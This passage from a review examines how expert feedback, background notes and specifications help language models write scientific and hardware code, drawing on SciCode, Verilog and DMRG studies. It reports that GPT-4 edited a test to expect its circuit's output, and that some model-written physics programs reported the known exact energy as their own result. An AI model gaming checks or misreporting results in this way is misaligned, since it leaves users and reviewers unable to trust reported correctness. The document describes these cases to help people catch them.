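| Syntax and related errors | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| Calculation errors | 23 | 25 | 4 |
| Incomplete solutions | 142 | 99 | 55 |
| Wrong logical approach | 87 | 33 | 12 |
| Inefficient solutions | 23 | 20 | 19 |

The students almost eliminated calculation errors, which automatic debugging did not reduce. Neither approach helped much with inefficient solutions, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a person may have to change the code directly to fix those.

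When a comment correctly identified a fault, GPT-4 Turbo repaired it 87 percent of the time if a student wrote the comment and 75 percent if the automatic process did. Finding the fault was therefore the main obstacle, as in the experiment by Olausson and colleagues. The 24-point gain from the students' comments is less certain than that earlier result because no comparison group received the same number of extra automatic rounds.

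### Expert comments after automatic repair stalls

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, brought in a specialist only when error messages had stopped helping. The models wrote templates for Amazon's cloud service, which are text files listing the servers, storage, networks and permissions a customer wants. Amazon's software then builds these from the template. Writing a template requires knowledge of the cloud service as well as programming skill.

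Software checked each template's format, then its use of the template language, and finally whether Amazon could build it. At each check, a model could receive two general notices of failure and four full error messages. If the template still failed, a cloud engineer wrote up to four comments. The engineer could consult the error messages, the internet and a working template for the same task.

Six models attempted 153 tasks, and on the first attempt Amazon could build an average of 24.6 percent of their templates. The share rose to 70.7 percent by the tenth attempt and 74.8 percent by the fifteenth. With the engineer's comments, every model exceeded 90 percent. The comments added between 2.6 and 37.9 percentage points, depending on the model, and the models that had done best without them had little room to improve. No group received extra automatic messages instead of the engineer's comments,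 but progress had slowed so much by the tenth attempt that a few more messages would probably have added little.

The models' most common error was to leave a value blank, such as the name of a network, as if the network already existed and the user would fill in its name. The error message reported only that the value was missing, so a person typically had to tell the model explicitly that the template had to create the network itself.

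Clearing every error message did not ensure that a template was right. A cloud expert listed the required components and settings for 51 of the tasks, and on average only 25.2 percent of the models' final templates had all of them. Some requests may have been too vague for a model to infer every setting. Security was also poor. The templates satisfied about three quarters of the security rules, but among templates to which any rules applied, only 8.4 percent satisfied all the rules that applied to them.

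The engineer's comments had the narrower aim of getting a failing template through the automatic checks. An expert who stops commenting once the error messages stop will miss the errors in the result that produce no message.

### How specific a hint has to be

The cloud engineer often told the model exactly what to write, while the participants in the 2023 experiment mostly explained the fault in words. These studies did not systematically vary the amount of detail in the feedback. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation for Low-Resource and Domain-Specific Programming Languages* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) describes one set of tests that did, although most of the feedback methods it covers rely on software such as compilers and verifiers.

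Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Hardware Design and Test*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to design eight small digital circuits in Verilog, a hardware description language, and to write tests for them. Software returned any error messages to the model, and a person stepped in when the same type of error had appeared three times. The person first gave a simple hint, which usually named the kind of mistake that causes such an error. If that failed, the person gave a moderate hint to help the model identify the specific mistake. An advanced hint gave the mistake's exact location and explained how to fix it.

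The researchers ran each task three times per model in April and May 2023. The table shows the number of conversations by the most specific help each one needed.

| Help needed to pass the tests | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Error messages from software | 9 | 2 |
| Simple hint | 8 | 4 |
| Moderate hint | 0 | 2 |
| Advanced hint | 4 | 0 |
| Failed | 2 | 14 |

Of the 12 conversations in which GPT-4 passed with a person's help, eight required the person only to name the kind of mistake, and four required the exact correction. This suggests starting with a short diagnosis and spelling out the correction only if the model cannot find it. However, the sample is small, and because everyone started with a simple hint, the tests don't show whether starting with a more detailed one would have saved time. More detailed hints did not help GPT-3.5 pass, although half of its failed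 conversations reached the 25-message limit.

Some circuits passed these tests but were wrong. Two of the eight GPT-4 circuits that passed after a simple hint were electronic dice whose rolls were not properly random. One gave a 2 on the first roll and a 1 on every later roll. The tests GPT-4 had written did not catch this, and the researchers found it by checking the designs themselves.

In another conversation, GPT-4's test expected the output 10000000, but the circuit produced 01111111. When asked to fix the problem, GPT-4 changed the test to expect 01111111. The researchers confirmed that the circuit was correct and the original test was wrong. If the circuit had been faulty, the same change would have hidden the fault, so a person who reports a failed test to the model also needs to know whether the program or the test is wrong.

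### What newer models changed

The experiments from 2023 and 2024 are now historical evidence about GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *ELABORATION* suggests how quickly they became dated, since o1-mini solved 59.3 percent of the unseen problems without any help, more than the 48.8 percent that the older GPT-4o solved with help from the simulated teacher.

The participants in the 2023 experiment had an advantage because GPT-4 often misdiagnosed its own mistakes. Models have since become much better at finding errors, at least in the policy papers that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used. The 1.58-fold gain therefore probably overstates how much a programmer's explanation helps a current model on a self-contained problem with good tests. Measuring how much of the advantage remains would require repeating the experiment with current models.

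Research on chip design moved in the same direction. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025) describes AutoChip, the next step after the tests with graded hints, as a system that removed the person from the loop. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a single attempt at each of 202 design tasks, with no hints. Such tests can show how often a model needs help, but not what a person should tell it.

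### Programming skill and knowledge of a field

Most of the people in these experiments were programmers commenting on programming problems. A competition problem contains everything a solver needs, so the programmers contributed skill in finding mistakes, which a better model can acquire. A domain expert may contribute information missing from the request, such as a convention, a measured value or a reason why the standard method fails. A physicist commenting on a simulation can provide such information and also identify what went wrong.

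A skilled programmer may find a misplaced index but miss a wrong physical assumption, while a biologist may recognize an impossible result but be unable to find its cause in the code. The experiments with professional programmers and computer science students therefore do not show how much a scientist's comments would help. The benefit could be smaller than in those experiments if the scientist cannot diagnose code, or larger if the model lacks a fact that only a specialist would supply.

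The cloud engineer and the chip designers come closest to being domain experts. *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer project in which one of the researchers, an experienced hardware engineer, guided GPT-4 through the design of a small processor. GPT-4 wrote all of the processor's Verilog code, and the engineer sent 125 messages and checked the results. This is a single case without a comparison group, so it cannot measure the value of the engineer's help, but it does show what knowledge of the field contributed.

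The engineer sometimes reported a fault without explaining it. In one message, the engineer told GPT-4 that a component failed when its width was set to one bit. GPT-4 identified the cause, a reference to a position outside the component's range, and added a special case for that width.

The specification, which the engineer and GPT-4 had developed together, also had a problem. The processor had an instruction that could skip the next two instructions, for example to avoid a jump to another part of the program. The engineer ran programs on a simulation of the processor and found that two instructions were not enough to set up and carry out a jump. Even code that followed the specification exactly would have been awkward to use. The engineer extended the skip to three instructions and had GPT-4 update the affected parts of the processor.

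## Benchmarks that supply scientists' steps, background and checks

Benchmarks that scientists build can measure the value of specialist knowledge more directly than the experiments with programmers can. The scientists write this knowledge down in advance, and researchers compare the programs a model writes with and without it. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of this kind, built mainly from scripts that scientists had written for their own research.

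### How scientists divided the problems

SciCode contains 80 problems from 16 subfields of mathematics and natural science. Scientists divided them into 338 steps, with a median of three steps per problem and a maximum of 15. The model writes one function for each step, and together the functions have to solve the whole problem.

For each step, the scientists described the task and listed the inputs and outputs. Where they thought it necessary, they added a background note with the theory and formulas. They also wrote a reference solution and tests. Some tests compare a function's output with the reference solution's, while others check it against known scientific results. For example, a program for the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, has to reproduce the known temperature of its phase transition, about 2.269 in the model's units.

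At least two scientists from the same field checked each problem, its solution and its tests. A scientist from another field then checked that the description was clear and complete. Finally, GPT-4 attempted the steps, and the scientists revised tests that had accepted wrong programs.

### One problem, step by step

One SciCode problem is to map the Chern number of the Haldane model, which describes electrons on a honeycomb lattice. The Chern number is an integer that determines how the material conducts electricity along its edges. It depends on the ratio m/t₂ and the angle φ, where m sets the energy difference between the two kinds of lattice site, t₂ is the strength of electron hops between next-nearest neighbours, and φ is the phase angle of those hops.

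| Step | What the function computes | What the background note supplies |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The Hamiltonian, a 2×2 matrix that gives the energies and states of an electron with a given momentum | The positions of neighbouring sites and a formula for each part of the matrix |
| 2 | The Chern number for one choice of m/t₂ and φ | A method that works on a grid of momenta, and the range of momenta to cover |
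| 3 | The Chern number for m/t₂ from −6 to 6 and φ from −π to π | No note |

The method in step 2 compares the electron's state at neighbouring grid points. Each comparison gives a complex number U of length 1. For every small square of the grid, the program combines the values on the four sides:

F = ln[(U_bottom · U_right) / (U_top · U_left)]

Adding F over all the squares and dividing by 2πi gives the Chern number. The note also specifies the rectangle of momenta that the grid must cover. If a program used a rectangle twice as wide, it would count every state twice and return 2 instead of 1. The answer would still be an integer, so it would look right to someone who did not know the model.

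The scientists supplied two reference results for the finished program. When m is zero, the Chern number must be 1 for positive φ and −1 for negative φ, and the whole map must resemble the one that Haldane published in 1988. Checking the first result would catch a wrong sign in the φ term of the Hamiltonian, which would swap 1 and −1 everywhere, but would miss a missing factor of 2 there. That mistake leaves the values at m = 0 unchanged, but the region with a nonzero Chern number extends to m/t₂ = 2.6 instead of 5.2. Comparing the whole map would reveal the mistake, and testing the Hamiltonian alone would do so two steps earlier.

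### Scores with and without the notes

Tian and colleagues tested ten models. In the setup they considered closest to real use, the model received the steps but no background notes, and each function built on the model's own earlier ones. On average, the models got 20 percent of the steps right without the notes and 28 percent with them. A problem counts as solved only if every step is right, and the average share of problems solved rose from 1.7 percent without the notes to 6.2 percent with them. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved three of the 65 test problems without the notes and eight with them.

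Faulty tests held these scores down. The audit in *SciCode-Verified* found 263 defects in the 65 test problems. Of these, 192 could make a correct program fail, and they affected 58 of the 64 problems the auditors kept. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, changed its SciCode grading in September so that slow but correct code no longer failed.

The auditors corrected the benchmark and ran several newer models with and without the notes. The table gives the percentage of steps and of whole problems that each model got right.

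| Model | Benchmark | Steps, no notes | Steps, with notes | Problems, no notes | Problems, with notes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Original | 25.0 | 35.4 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original | 26.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | Corrected | 68.1 | 90.2 | 46.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Corrected | 81.9 | 92.3 | 57.8 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Corrected | 80.5 | 97.2 | 51.6 | 87.5 |
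| GPT-5.5 | Corrected | 82.6 | 95.1 | 65.6 | 90.6 |

The notes still made a large difference in 2026. GPT-5.5 failed 50 of the 287 steps without them and 14 with them, a 72 percent reduction. In 2024, the notes reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures by only 13 percent, probably in part because the older models often could not program a formula even when they had it. The defective tests also kept the reduction small, because correct programs failed them with or without the notes.

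Most of these scores come from a single run, so differences of a few points between models mean little. But all five models that the auditors tested with and without the notes did worse without them, by at least 10 points on steps and 20 on whole problems.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest with the notes, solving 98.3 percent of steps and 92.2 percent of problems, but the auditors did not report its score without the notes. They collected all their scores in June and July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The difference therefore persisted until at least the middle of the year, and newer models may have narrowed it.

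SciCode leaderboards do not show how much the scientists' background notes help a model. They give one figure per model, the share of steps passed, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the Artificial Analysis scores. Berkeley Lab gives every model the notes so that small models can compete, according to its *About SciCode*. Artificial Analysis no longer lists SciCode among the tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

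### What the notes contributed

The auditors examined 31 steps that at least two of three leading models failed without the notes but passed with them. Some steps required a long derivation. For a problem about nanoparticles in laser traps, each model produced a different Hamiltonian. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the stiffness of the trap, Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled it, and GPT-5.5 left out a shift in the particles' frequencies.

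Other steps depended on specialist knowledge, for example that light scattered straight back changes its momentum by twice its original value. In a finite element problem, the request already stated an unusual form of the equations, but all three models replaced it with the textbook version. They used the right form when the background note repeated the equations at the step that needed them. In a long request, an expert can likewise restate an unusual choice where it applies.

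In a molecular simulation, the models chose the right method but made small mistakes, such as halving a half-step twice. The note prevented these mistakes, so the difference between the scores with and without notes includes some ordinary programming errors as well as knowledge gaps.

In another respect, the gap understates what experts contributed. Of the 177 defects that took specialist knowledge to recognize, 77 were conventions that the original problems had left unspecified. One problem asked for a standard matrix factorization, and the reference solution included a final operation that only flips signs. Programs that omitted it were equally valid but failed the test. The corrected problem states the convention whether or not the model receives the notes, so even the scores without notes benefit from an audit that a scientist's first request usually hasn't had.

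### How an early mistake spoils later steps

A later function in SciCode can call an earlier one, so one wrong function can produce wrong results in several steps. Even when the steps do not affect each other, small risks add up. If a program has ten independent steps and each is right 95 percent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

Suppose a person checks each step, catches every mistake and asks for one more attempt, which also succeeds 95 percent of the time. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and the chance of getting all ten right rises to about 98 percent. The table compares this with weaker checks.

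| How the person checks | All ten steps right | Average number of steps written |
|---|---:|---:|
| No check | 60% | 10 |
| Each step, noticing half of the mistakes | 77% | 10.25 |
| Only the final result, then all ten steps again if it is wrong | 84% | 14 |
| Each step, noticing every mistake | 98% | 10.5 |

Checking each step takes little work because the model rewrites only the faulty step. But if the person misses half the mistakes, checking each step helps less than a reliable check of the final result.

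Steps do not fail independently of one another. The 14 steps that GPT-5.5 failed with the notes belonged to only six problems, whereas 14 failures scattered at random would have affected about a dozen. Failures cluster because some problems are harder than others and because one error can cause the next. The chance of a fully correct program is therefore higher than the product of its steps' success rates.

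Retries, however, help less than the table implies, because a model that has misread a convention may well misread it again. The tests it writes may also contain the same mistake, as some of the agent-written tests for finite element programs did.

Tian and colleagues also gave three models the reference solutions to earlier steps instead of the models' own. Success on the next step generally rose with the number of correct functions supplied but fell after nine, possibly because the input was too long. Later steps may also differ in difficulty, so the rise does not isolate the effect of correct earlier solutions.

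A model may need only a short description of the earlier code. Raghavan and Mallick (2026), in *No Test Cases, No Problem*, built a system that gives the model the headers of earlier functions and a one-sentence summary of each. With GPT-4o, the system solved 12 of the 65 test problems, while a version that supplied all the earlier code solved four. The two versions also differed in other ways, so input length may not explain the whole gap.

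### Written checks and runnable checks

An expert can describe a check in words or supply it as a program that the model runs on its own code. Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Rules to Tools*. They took saved programs that had failed the SciCode benchmark's tests on 15 problems. A coding agent based on a DeepSeek model tried to repair each program twice under each of two conditions. In both conditions, the agent could run Python and had the same written checks, including the inputs to try and the permitted error. In one condition, it also had the checks as a ready-made tool.

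The agent repaired 26 of 30 programs with the written checks alone and 29 with the tool. On a separate set of 12 problems, it repaired 13 of 24 programs in each condition.

Ning and colleagues calculated a 95 percent interval for the difference between the tool and the written checks on the first eight of the 15 problems. It runs from 12.5 percentage points in favour of the written checks to 43.75 in favour of the tool, so it includes zero. Problem 77 alone accounts for the tool's lead in that group. The agent repaired the program for that problem in both attempts with the tool and in neither attempt without it. However, the tool had found nothing wrong with the original program, and the agent corrected the faults later using ordinary Python.

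The checks themselves missed a great deal. All 15 original programs were wrong, but the prepared checks flagged only three of them.

A check can test the right function but the wrong property. The researchers deliberately transposed a table of rotation coefficients, which reverses the direction of the rotation. The faulty code still passed checks that a rotation by zero changes nothing, that a rotation followed by its inverse returns to the start, and that lengths stay the same. Only a check that rotated a known field and compared its values at specific points detected the fault.

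The tool had a larger lead on five problems that the researchers had used while developing the checks, with seven repairs out of ten compared with three. That result is weaker evidence, because the checks may suit those problems unusually well. Across the 15 main problems, the tool increased computing time by 87 percent and reduced the amount of text the model produced by about 5 percent.

These results give an expert little reason to turn every written check into a tool. They do not show how much the checks themselves helped, because the agent had the written checks in both conditions. The researchers wrote or reviewed the checks beforehand and did not record how long that took.

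### Tests from exactly solvable cases

Physicists often test a new program on a case whose answer they already know. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations*, built this check into a system of AI agents called PhysVEC. It tries to reproduce published calculations of how large numbers of quantum particles behave together.

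One agent writes the program as a set of separate functions. A second agent runs each function alone and then in combination to find programming errors. Deng and colleagues justify this with the same multiplication as above. If each of N functions works with probability p, the whole program works with probability p^N. Separate tests also save time, because an ordinary run stops at the first error, while separate runs can expose faults in several functions at once.

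A third agent checks the physics. It first compares the program with a human-written list of requirements for the task. It then runs the program on cases where the answer is known from an exact calculation on a small system, a symmetry or an established formula. Finally, it increases the precision of the calculation until the result stops changing.

The Hubbard model, which describes particles that hop between sites and interact when they share one, gives a simple example of an exact case. With two particles of opposite spin on two sites, the lowest possible energy is

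E = (U − √(U² + 16t²)) / 2,

where t is the strength of hopping and U the interaction energy. For t = 1 and U = −4, this is −4.83. A physicist can run a program intended for 200 sites with only two and compare the result. If the program counted every hop twice, it would return −6.47.

In their main example, Deng and colleagues asked for the density of atoms in a trap, using a Hubbard model with 200 sites. The language model set the wrong trap depth and omitted a rescaling of the density. A two-site test without the trap would have missed both faults. The agent found them by using the expert's written list of requirements, and the corrected program then passed all six physics tests with known answers.

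A symmetry check would have exposed an error in one of the rival programs, which had no such checks. The program's atoms were off-centre in the trap, even though the trap was the same on both sides.

The scientific tests covered only five of the benchmark's 100 tasks, because they required so much computing. With each of the four models, all from 2025, PhysVEC reproduced more of the five than simpler agents did. Only PhysVEC had the expert's list of requirements, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to write the lists and choose the tests.

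### Hidden assumptions in particle physics programs

Both PhysVEC and SciCode divide a program so that tests can locate mistakes. Dividing a program can also reveal choices that nobody made deliberately. Hammad and Nojiri's system traces how a program calculates each requested quantity. They used it to compare four programs for the same analysis of Higgs bosons that decay into two tau particles and appear with two jets (narrow sprays of particles).

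The request excluded events containing a b-jet, a jet that comes from a bottom quark. One program checked for b-jets only among jets that met requirements on momentum and direction, while another checked all jets, so only the first would keep an event whose sole b-jet failed those requirements. The programs also differed in whether they filled the control plots before or after the final selection of events. The request did not specify either choice, so all these versions were reasonable readings of it.

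Another difference was a plain error. One program was supposed to measure the angle between the pair of taus and the pair of jets, but it measured the angle between the most energetic tau and the most energetic jet. The program still ran and produced a plausible plot, though the error can be large. For example, two taus of nearly equal momentum at right angles combine into a pair that points about 45 degrees away from each of them.

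Hammad and Nojiri addressed this by having the model construct each pair as a named object and then use that object in every later calculation. Programs from repeated runs then agreed with one another more often, especially those from smaller models. A physicist can also inspect the object's definition, which is easier than reconstructing it from several formulas. The evidence comes from five analyses that the researchers assessed themselves, and they did not test whether other physicists would notice more errors this way.

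### Dividing a problem that nobody has solved

In all these benchmarks, the experts worked beforehand on problems with known solutions. In SciCode, the experts had a working program for each problem when they chose its steps, and they gave the model those steps whether or not it also received background notes. The scores therefore measure how much the notes help a model that already has a good decomposition, not how much the decomposition helps.

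Raghavan and Mallick describe a related difficulty with tests, which they call a verification cycle. To write a test that compares an output with the correct answer, a scientist has to know the answer, but in new research that is what the program is supposed to find. Exactly solvable cases and symmetries partly solve this, since a physicist can know the energy for two sites without knowing it for 200. Someone still has to recognize which simple cases test the uncertain parts of the program.

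Their own system uses worked solutions to other problems as a guide instead of tests of this kind. With GPT-4o, this raised the number of solved SciCode problems from 7 to 12 out of 65. The system still needed expertise, because scientists had written those solutions too.

Specifications written for one algorithm can show how much an expert can achieve by writing everything down in advance, and studies of people dividing their own tasks can show whether they find useful steps. A scientist with a new problem may also have to change the steps while working, as the engineer in the *Chip-Chat* project changed the processor's specification after trying to write programs for it. SciCode's steps are fixed, and the model has no one to ask when they do not suit the problem.

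## Repeated attempts to program two physics algorithms from papers

The scientists who divided SciCode's problems already had working programs. A physicist programming a method from a published paper starts with less, because papers explain the theory but leave out many decisions a programmer has to make. In *From Paper to Program* (2026), Yi Zhou, a physicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had language models program the same two algorithms many times. Zhou compared attempts in which the model worked directly from the paper with guided attempts in which it worked from a detailed specification. Models wrote both the specifications and the code.

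### The two algorithms

A chain of quantum spins is hard to simulate because a complete description needs one complex number for every combination of up and down spins, which is about a million numbers for 20 spins and about 10¹⁸ for 60. Catarina and Murta (2023), in *Density-matrix renormalization group*, give an example from chemistry. A simple model of benzene, with six electron orbitals, needs 4 kilobytes of memory, while the same model of a molecule with 22 orbitals needs 8 terabytes.

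The density-matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which Steven White introduced in 1992, avoids storing all these numbers. It cuts the chain in two, keeps the states of each half that contribute most to the state of the whole chain, and discards the rest. Keeping fairly few states usually gives an accurate result for one-dimensional systems with short-range interactions.

Modern versions store the result as a matrix product state, which has a few small matrices for each site of the chain. Multiplying one matrix from each site gives the number for one combination of spins. The size of the matrices, called the bond dimension, is the number of states the program keeps at each cut. With a bond dimension of 64, a chain of 60 spins needs about half a million numbers instead of 10¹⁸. The program sweeps along the chain and adjusts two neighbouring sites at a time until the energy stops falling.

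For this task, the models worked from Schollwöck's *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010), a review of about 100 pages that includes worked examples and outlines of several parts of the program.

The other algorithm converts a paired-fermion state into a matrix product state. Fermions are particles, such as electrons, whose joint state changes sign when two of them trade places. Paired-fermion states describe superconductors, among other systems. *Matrix product states for Hartree-Fock-Bogoliubov wave functions* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents the method in five pages, without code. Physicists can use the converted state as a starting point for DMRG, which might otherwise settle on a state that does not have the lowest energy.

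It is easy to get a plus or minus sign wrong in this conversion. Jin and colleagues calculate each matrix entry as a Pfaffian, whose sign depends on the order in which the program lists the particles. For example, the matrix with rows (0, a) and (−a, 0) has Pfaffian a. Swapping the two particles changes it to −a, so the program has to follow one ordering rule throughout.

The article briefly mentions a related difficulty. Each state the program keeps has an arbitrary sign, which cancels because the program uses the same state for one site and again for the next. If a program recalculates the states for the next site, some signs may come out differently and no longer cancel. The converted state can then have the correct length (norm) of 1 but the wrong energy.

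### From paper to specification to code

In the guided attempts, one model extracted the equations from the paper into a draft. The DMRG draft mixed up array indices and included operations that would have exhausted the computer's memory. Another model therefore rewrote it as a specification that named every index and gave the shape of every array and the order of the calculations. A coding model then wrote the Python program from the specification. The same model could fill more than one of these roles.

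For the fermion conversion, Zhou added a review between the specification and the code. The review followed a checklist and found ambiguities in specifications that the model writing them had marked as ready for coding. The workflow also included gates, which are checks a program must pass before the next stage. For example, the signs and the norm had to be right before the program attempted the full benchmark of 60 sites. After coding, the model had to write a report explaining how it had calculated each result.

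Zhou's feedback consisted of error messages and descriptions of implausible physical results. One permitted comment was that the entropy of the AKLT model had fallen to zero in the middle of the chain. The AKLT model is a chain of magnetic atoms with a known exact solution, and this entropy measures how strongly the two sides of a cut are linked. In the exact solution, each cut away from the ends has two equally weighted states, so the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. An entropy of zero means that only one state is left and the two sides are not linked.

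Zhou did not read the code, point to a faulty line or supply a formula, so the model had to work out the cause. The prompts also left out the exact values Zhou used to judge the programs. Each comment still gave the model the valuable information that a program had run to the end but produced a wrong result.

### DMRG from a long review

To pass, a DMRG program had to reproduce known results for the AKLT model and the Heisenberg chain, another standard model of a magnet. It also had to use a memory-saving method that both the direct and the guided requests asked for. The Heisenberg chain's energy per site approaches 1/4 − ln 2, or about −0.4431, as the chain gets longer. Zhou reports an estimate of −0.4427 from the guided programs.

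Four models wrote specifications and the same four wrote code, which made 16 pairings. The last column lists the feedback rounds for specifications by Kimi, Gemini, GPT and Claude, in that order.

| Model writing the code | Direct attempts passed | Rounds, direct | Guided attempts passed | Rounds, guided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 of 3 | 1–3 | 4 of 4 | 6, 5, 7, 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 4 | 7–11 (failure: 32) | 4 of 4 | 1, 7, 7, 11 |
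| GPT 5.4 | 0 of 3 | over 20 | 4 of 4 | 7, 7, 13, 10 |
| Kimi Agent | 0 of 3 | over 20 | 4 of 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All | 6 of 13 | | 16 of 16 | |

Kimi Agent debugged its own code in the guided attempts, so its zeros mean only that it needed no debugging rounds with a person.

Most of the improvement came from GPT 5.4 and Kimi Agent, which together failed all six attempts without the specification and succeeded in all eight with it. If the specification had made no difference, all eight successes would have fallen among the attempts with it by chance only once in 3,003 times. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, although they shared prompts and source material, but the contrast is still too large to dismiss.

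Gemini succeeded every time without a specification and needed more rounds of feedback with one. If a model can already program the method from the source, an expert may therefore save no effort by preparing a specification first.

GPT 5.4 and Kimi Agent each received more than 20 rounds of comments from a physicist but still did not produce a correct program from the review. In the failed attempts, models would fix one index error and then reintroduce another they had corrected earlier, whereas each repair in the successful attempts left the working parts of the program intact.

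The paper's first version, from April 2026, reported the 16 successes and stated that direct requests for a DMRG program reliably fail. Zhou later gave direct attempts the same kind of feedback as guided ones, and nearly half succeeded, which changed the paper's argument.

The April version also credited the formal mathematical layout of the specifications. Zhou later tested this by having GPT 5.4 rewrite one of its own successful specifications in ordinary English, keeping all the technical content, including every index convention, array shape and sequence of operations. GPT 5.4 then produced a correct program in both attempts, after four and seven rounds, compared with seven to 13 rounds for the formal specifications. Formal notation was evidently not necessary, though two attempts are too few to show that prose works better.

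### A matrix that the program should never store

GPT 5.4 and Kimi Agent usually failed at DMRG because they stored a large matrix that the request had told them to avoid. The matrix appears each time the program adjusts two neighbouring spins. Each spin can be up or down, and if the program keeps 40 states on either side, there are

2 × 2 × 40 × 40 = 6,400

combinations. The matrix that determines their energies has 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns. Each entry is a complex number that takes 16 bytes, so the whole matrix needs

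6,400 × 6,400 × 16 = 655,360,000 bytes,

or about 0.65 GB. A laptop can hold that, but keeping 80 states instead of 40 multiplies the requirement by 16, to about 10.5 GB.

The specification required a method that finds the lowest energy by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. A program can often calculate such a product without storing the matrix. For example, if every entry of a matrix were 1, the program could just add up the numbers in the vector and put the sum in every position of the result.

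The DMRG matrix has a more complicated structure, but the program can get the same product by multiplying the vector by several small arrays in turn. For the Heisenberg chain, the two arrays that summarize the rest of the chain each contain 5 × 40 × 40 = 8,000 numbers, or 128 kilobytes. Keeping twice as many states makes them only four times as large.

Both methods give the same energy for a small chain, so testing the energy there would not distinguish them. The difference appears when a larger calculation runs out of memory. All the direct requests had asked for the memory-saving method by name. The specifications also set out the sequence of multiplications, which GPT 5.4 and Kimi Agent apparently needed.

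### Fermion conversion from a five-page article

The benchmark for the fermion conversion was a Kitaev chain of 60 sites. None of the direct attempts passed, although each could go through up to 30 rounds of automatic debugging. Of the 26 guided attempts, 11 passed. The table divides them by who wrote the specification.

| Model writing the code | Its own specification | Another model's | Consolidated specification |
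|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.5 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 of 2 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 4 of 11 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 7 |

In the first two columns, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed all eight attempts in which they wrote the code, and the other models failed all 11 of theirs. The overall pass rate of 42 percent is therefore not very informative, because a different mix of models would have changed it.

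Four models could not turn their own specifications into working programs, but GPT 5.5 succeeded with those specifications. The same models also failed when they received GPT 5.5's specification. Zhou concludes that a project can fail either because the paper leaves out necessary knowledge or because the coding model cannot implement even a good specification. The results fit this explanation, but they do not show that the four models' specifications were complete. GPT 5.5 may have filled gaps from its own knowledge, since some coding models corrected inconsistencies in the specifications they received.

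For the last column, GPT 5.5 combined specifications by five models into one document and added instructions for avoiding the errors that had already occurred. Three models that had previously failed then passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.6 kept making the same kinds of mistakes, even though the new document addressed them explicitly. The three passes show the value of recording why earlier attempts failed, but a scientist programming a method for the first time has no such record.

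Many failed programs gave correct results for up to four sites, but then either went wrong at five or could not reach 60 sites. Some sign errors do not appear in the smallest cases, so tests on small, exactly solvable cases, like those in PhysVEC, need to cover a range of sizes.

Other programs had the right formulas but were too slow. With a bond dimension of 256, each site has 2 × 256 × 256 = 131,072 matrix entries, and calculating every one from scratch repeats a lot of work. For a closely related conversion with N sites and a bond dimension of χ, *TeMFpy* (Hille and Szabó, 2025) reduces the work per site from roughly χ²N³ operations to N³ + χ²(log χ)³. With N = 60, χ = 256 and logarithms to base 2, this is about 34 million operations instead of 14 billion, ignoring constant factors.

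Zhou argues that the models could not have copied a program for this method because, to Zhou's knowledge, nobody had released one. TeMFpy, a public Python library, has converted the same kind of state since October 2025, but it uses a different algorithm. A copy of it would not have met Zhou's requirements, which included a matrix decomposition that TeMFpy avoids. Zhou's rules also barred the models from searching the web. A model could still have learned useful conventions from the library or its documentation during training, but any such knowledge was not enough by itself, since every direct attempt failed.

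### When a program reports the known answer as its own

Some of the failed programs reported excellent results. The benchmark compares two energies for the Kitaev chain. A program can calculate the exact energy from a table of correlations between the particles, which is only 120 by 120 for 60 sites. It should then calculate the energy again from the matrix product state it has built. The difference, divided by the number of sites, measures the conversion error.

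Several programs used the exact energy both as the reference and as the energy of the converted state, so comparing the two did not test the conversion. Suppose the exact energy is −60 and a sign error gives the converted state an energy of −54. With 60 sites, the true error is 6/60 = 0.1 per site, which is 10,000 times the permitted 0.00001. If the program reports −60 as the energy of the converted state, the error appears to be zero.

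Zhou's rule requires the specification to define what each reported value is and how the program calculates it. For this benchmark, the program must calculate the energy of the converted state by multiplying out the state's matrices. After coding, the model must describe the calculation in its report so that a reviewer can see whether it matches the specification. The report could still be dishonest or mistaken, so the surest check is to trace the value through the code.

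Zhou's claim that the substitution cannot be detected from the benchmark numbers alone is too strong when the substitution is a plain copy. A real conversion discards some states, so it leaves a small error that shrinks as the bond dimension grows, as Jin and colleagues found for the same chain. An error of zero at every bond dimension is therefore suspicious, and Zhou's own list of permitted comments includes one about an energy identical to the exact value.

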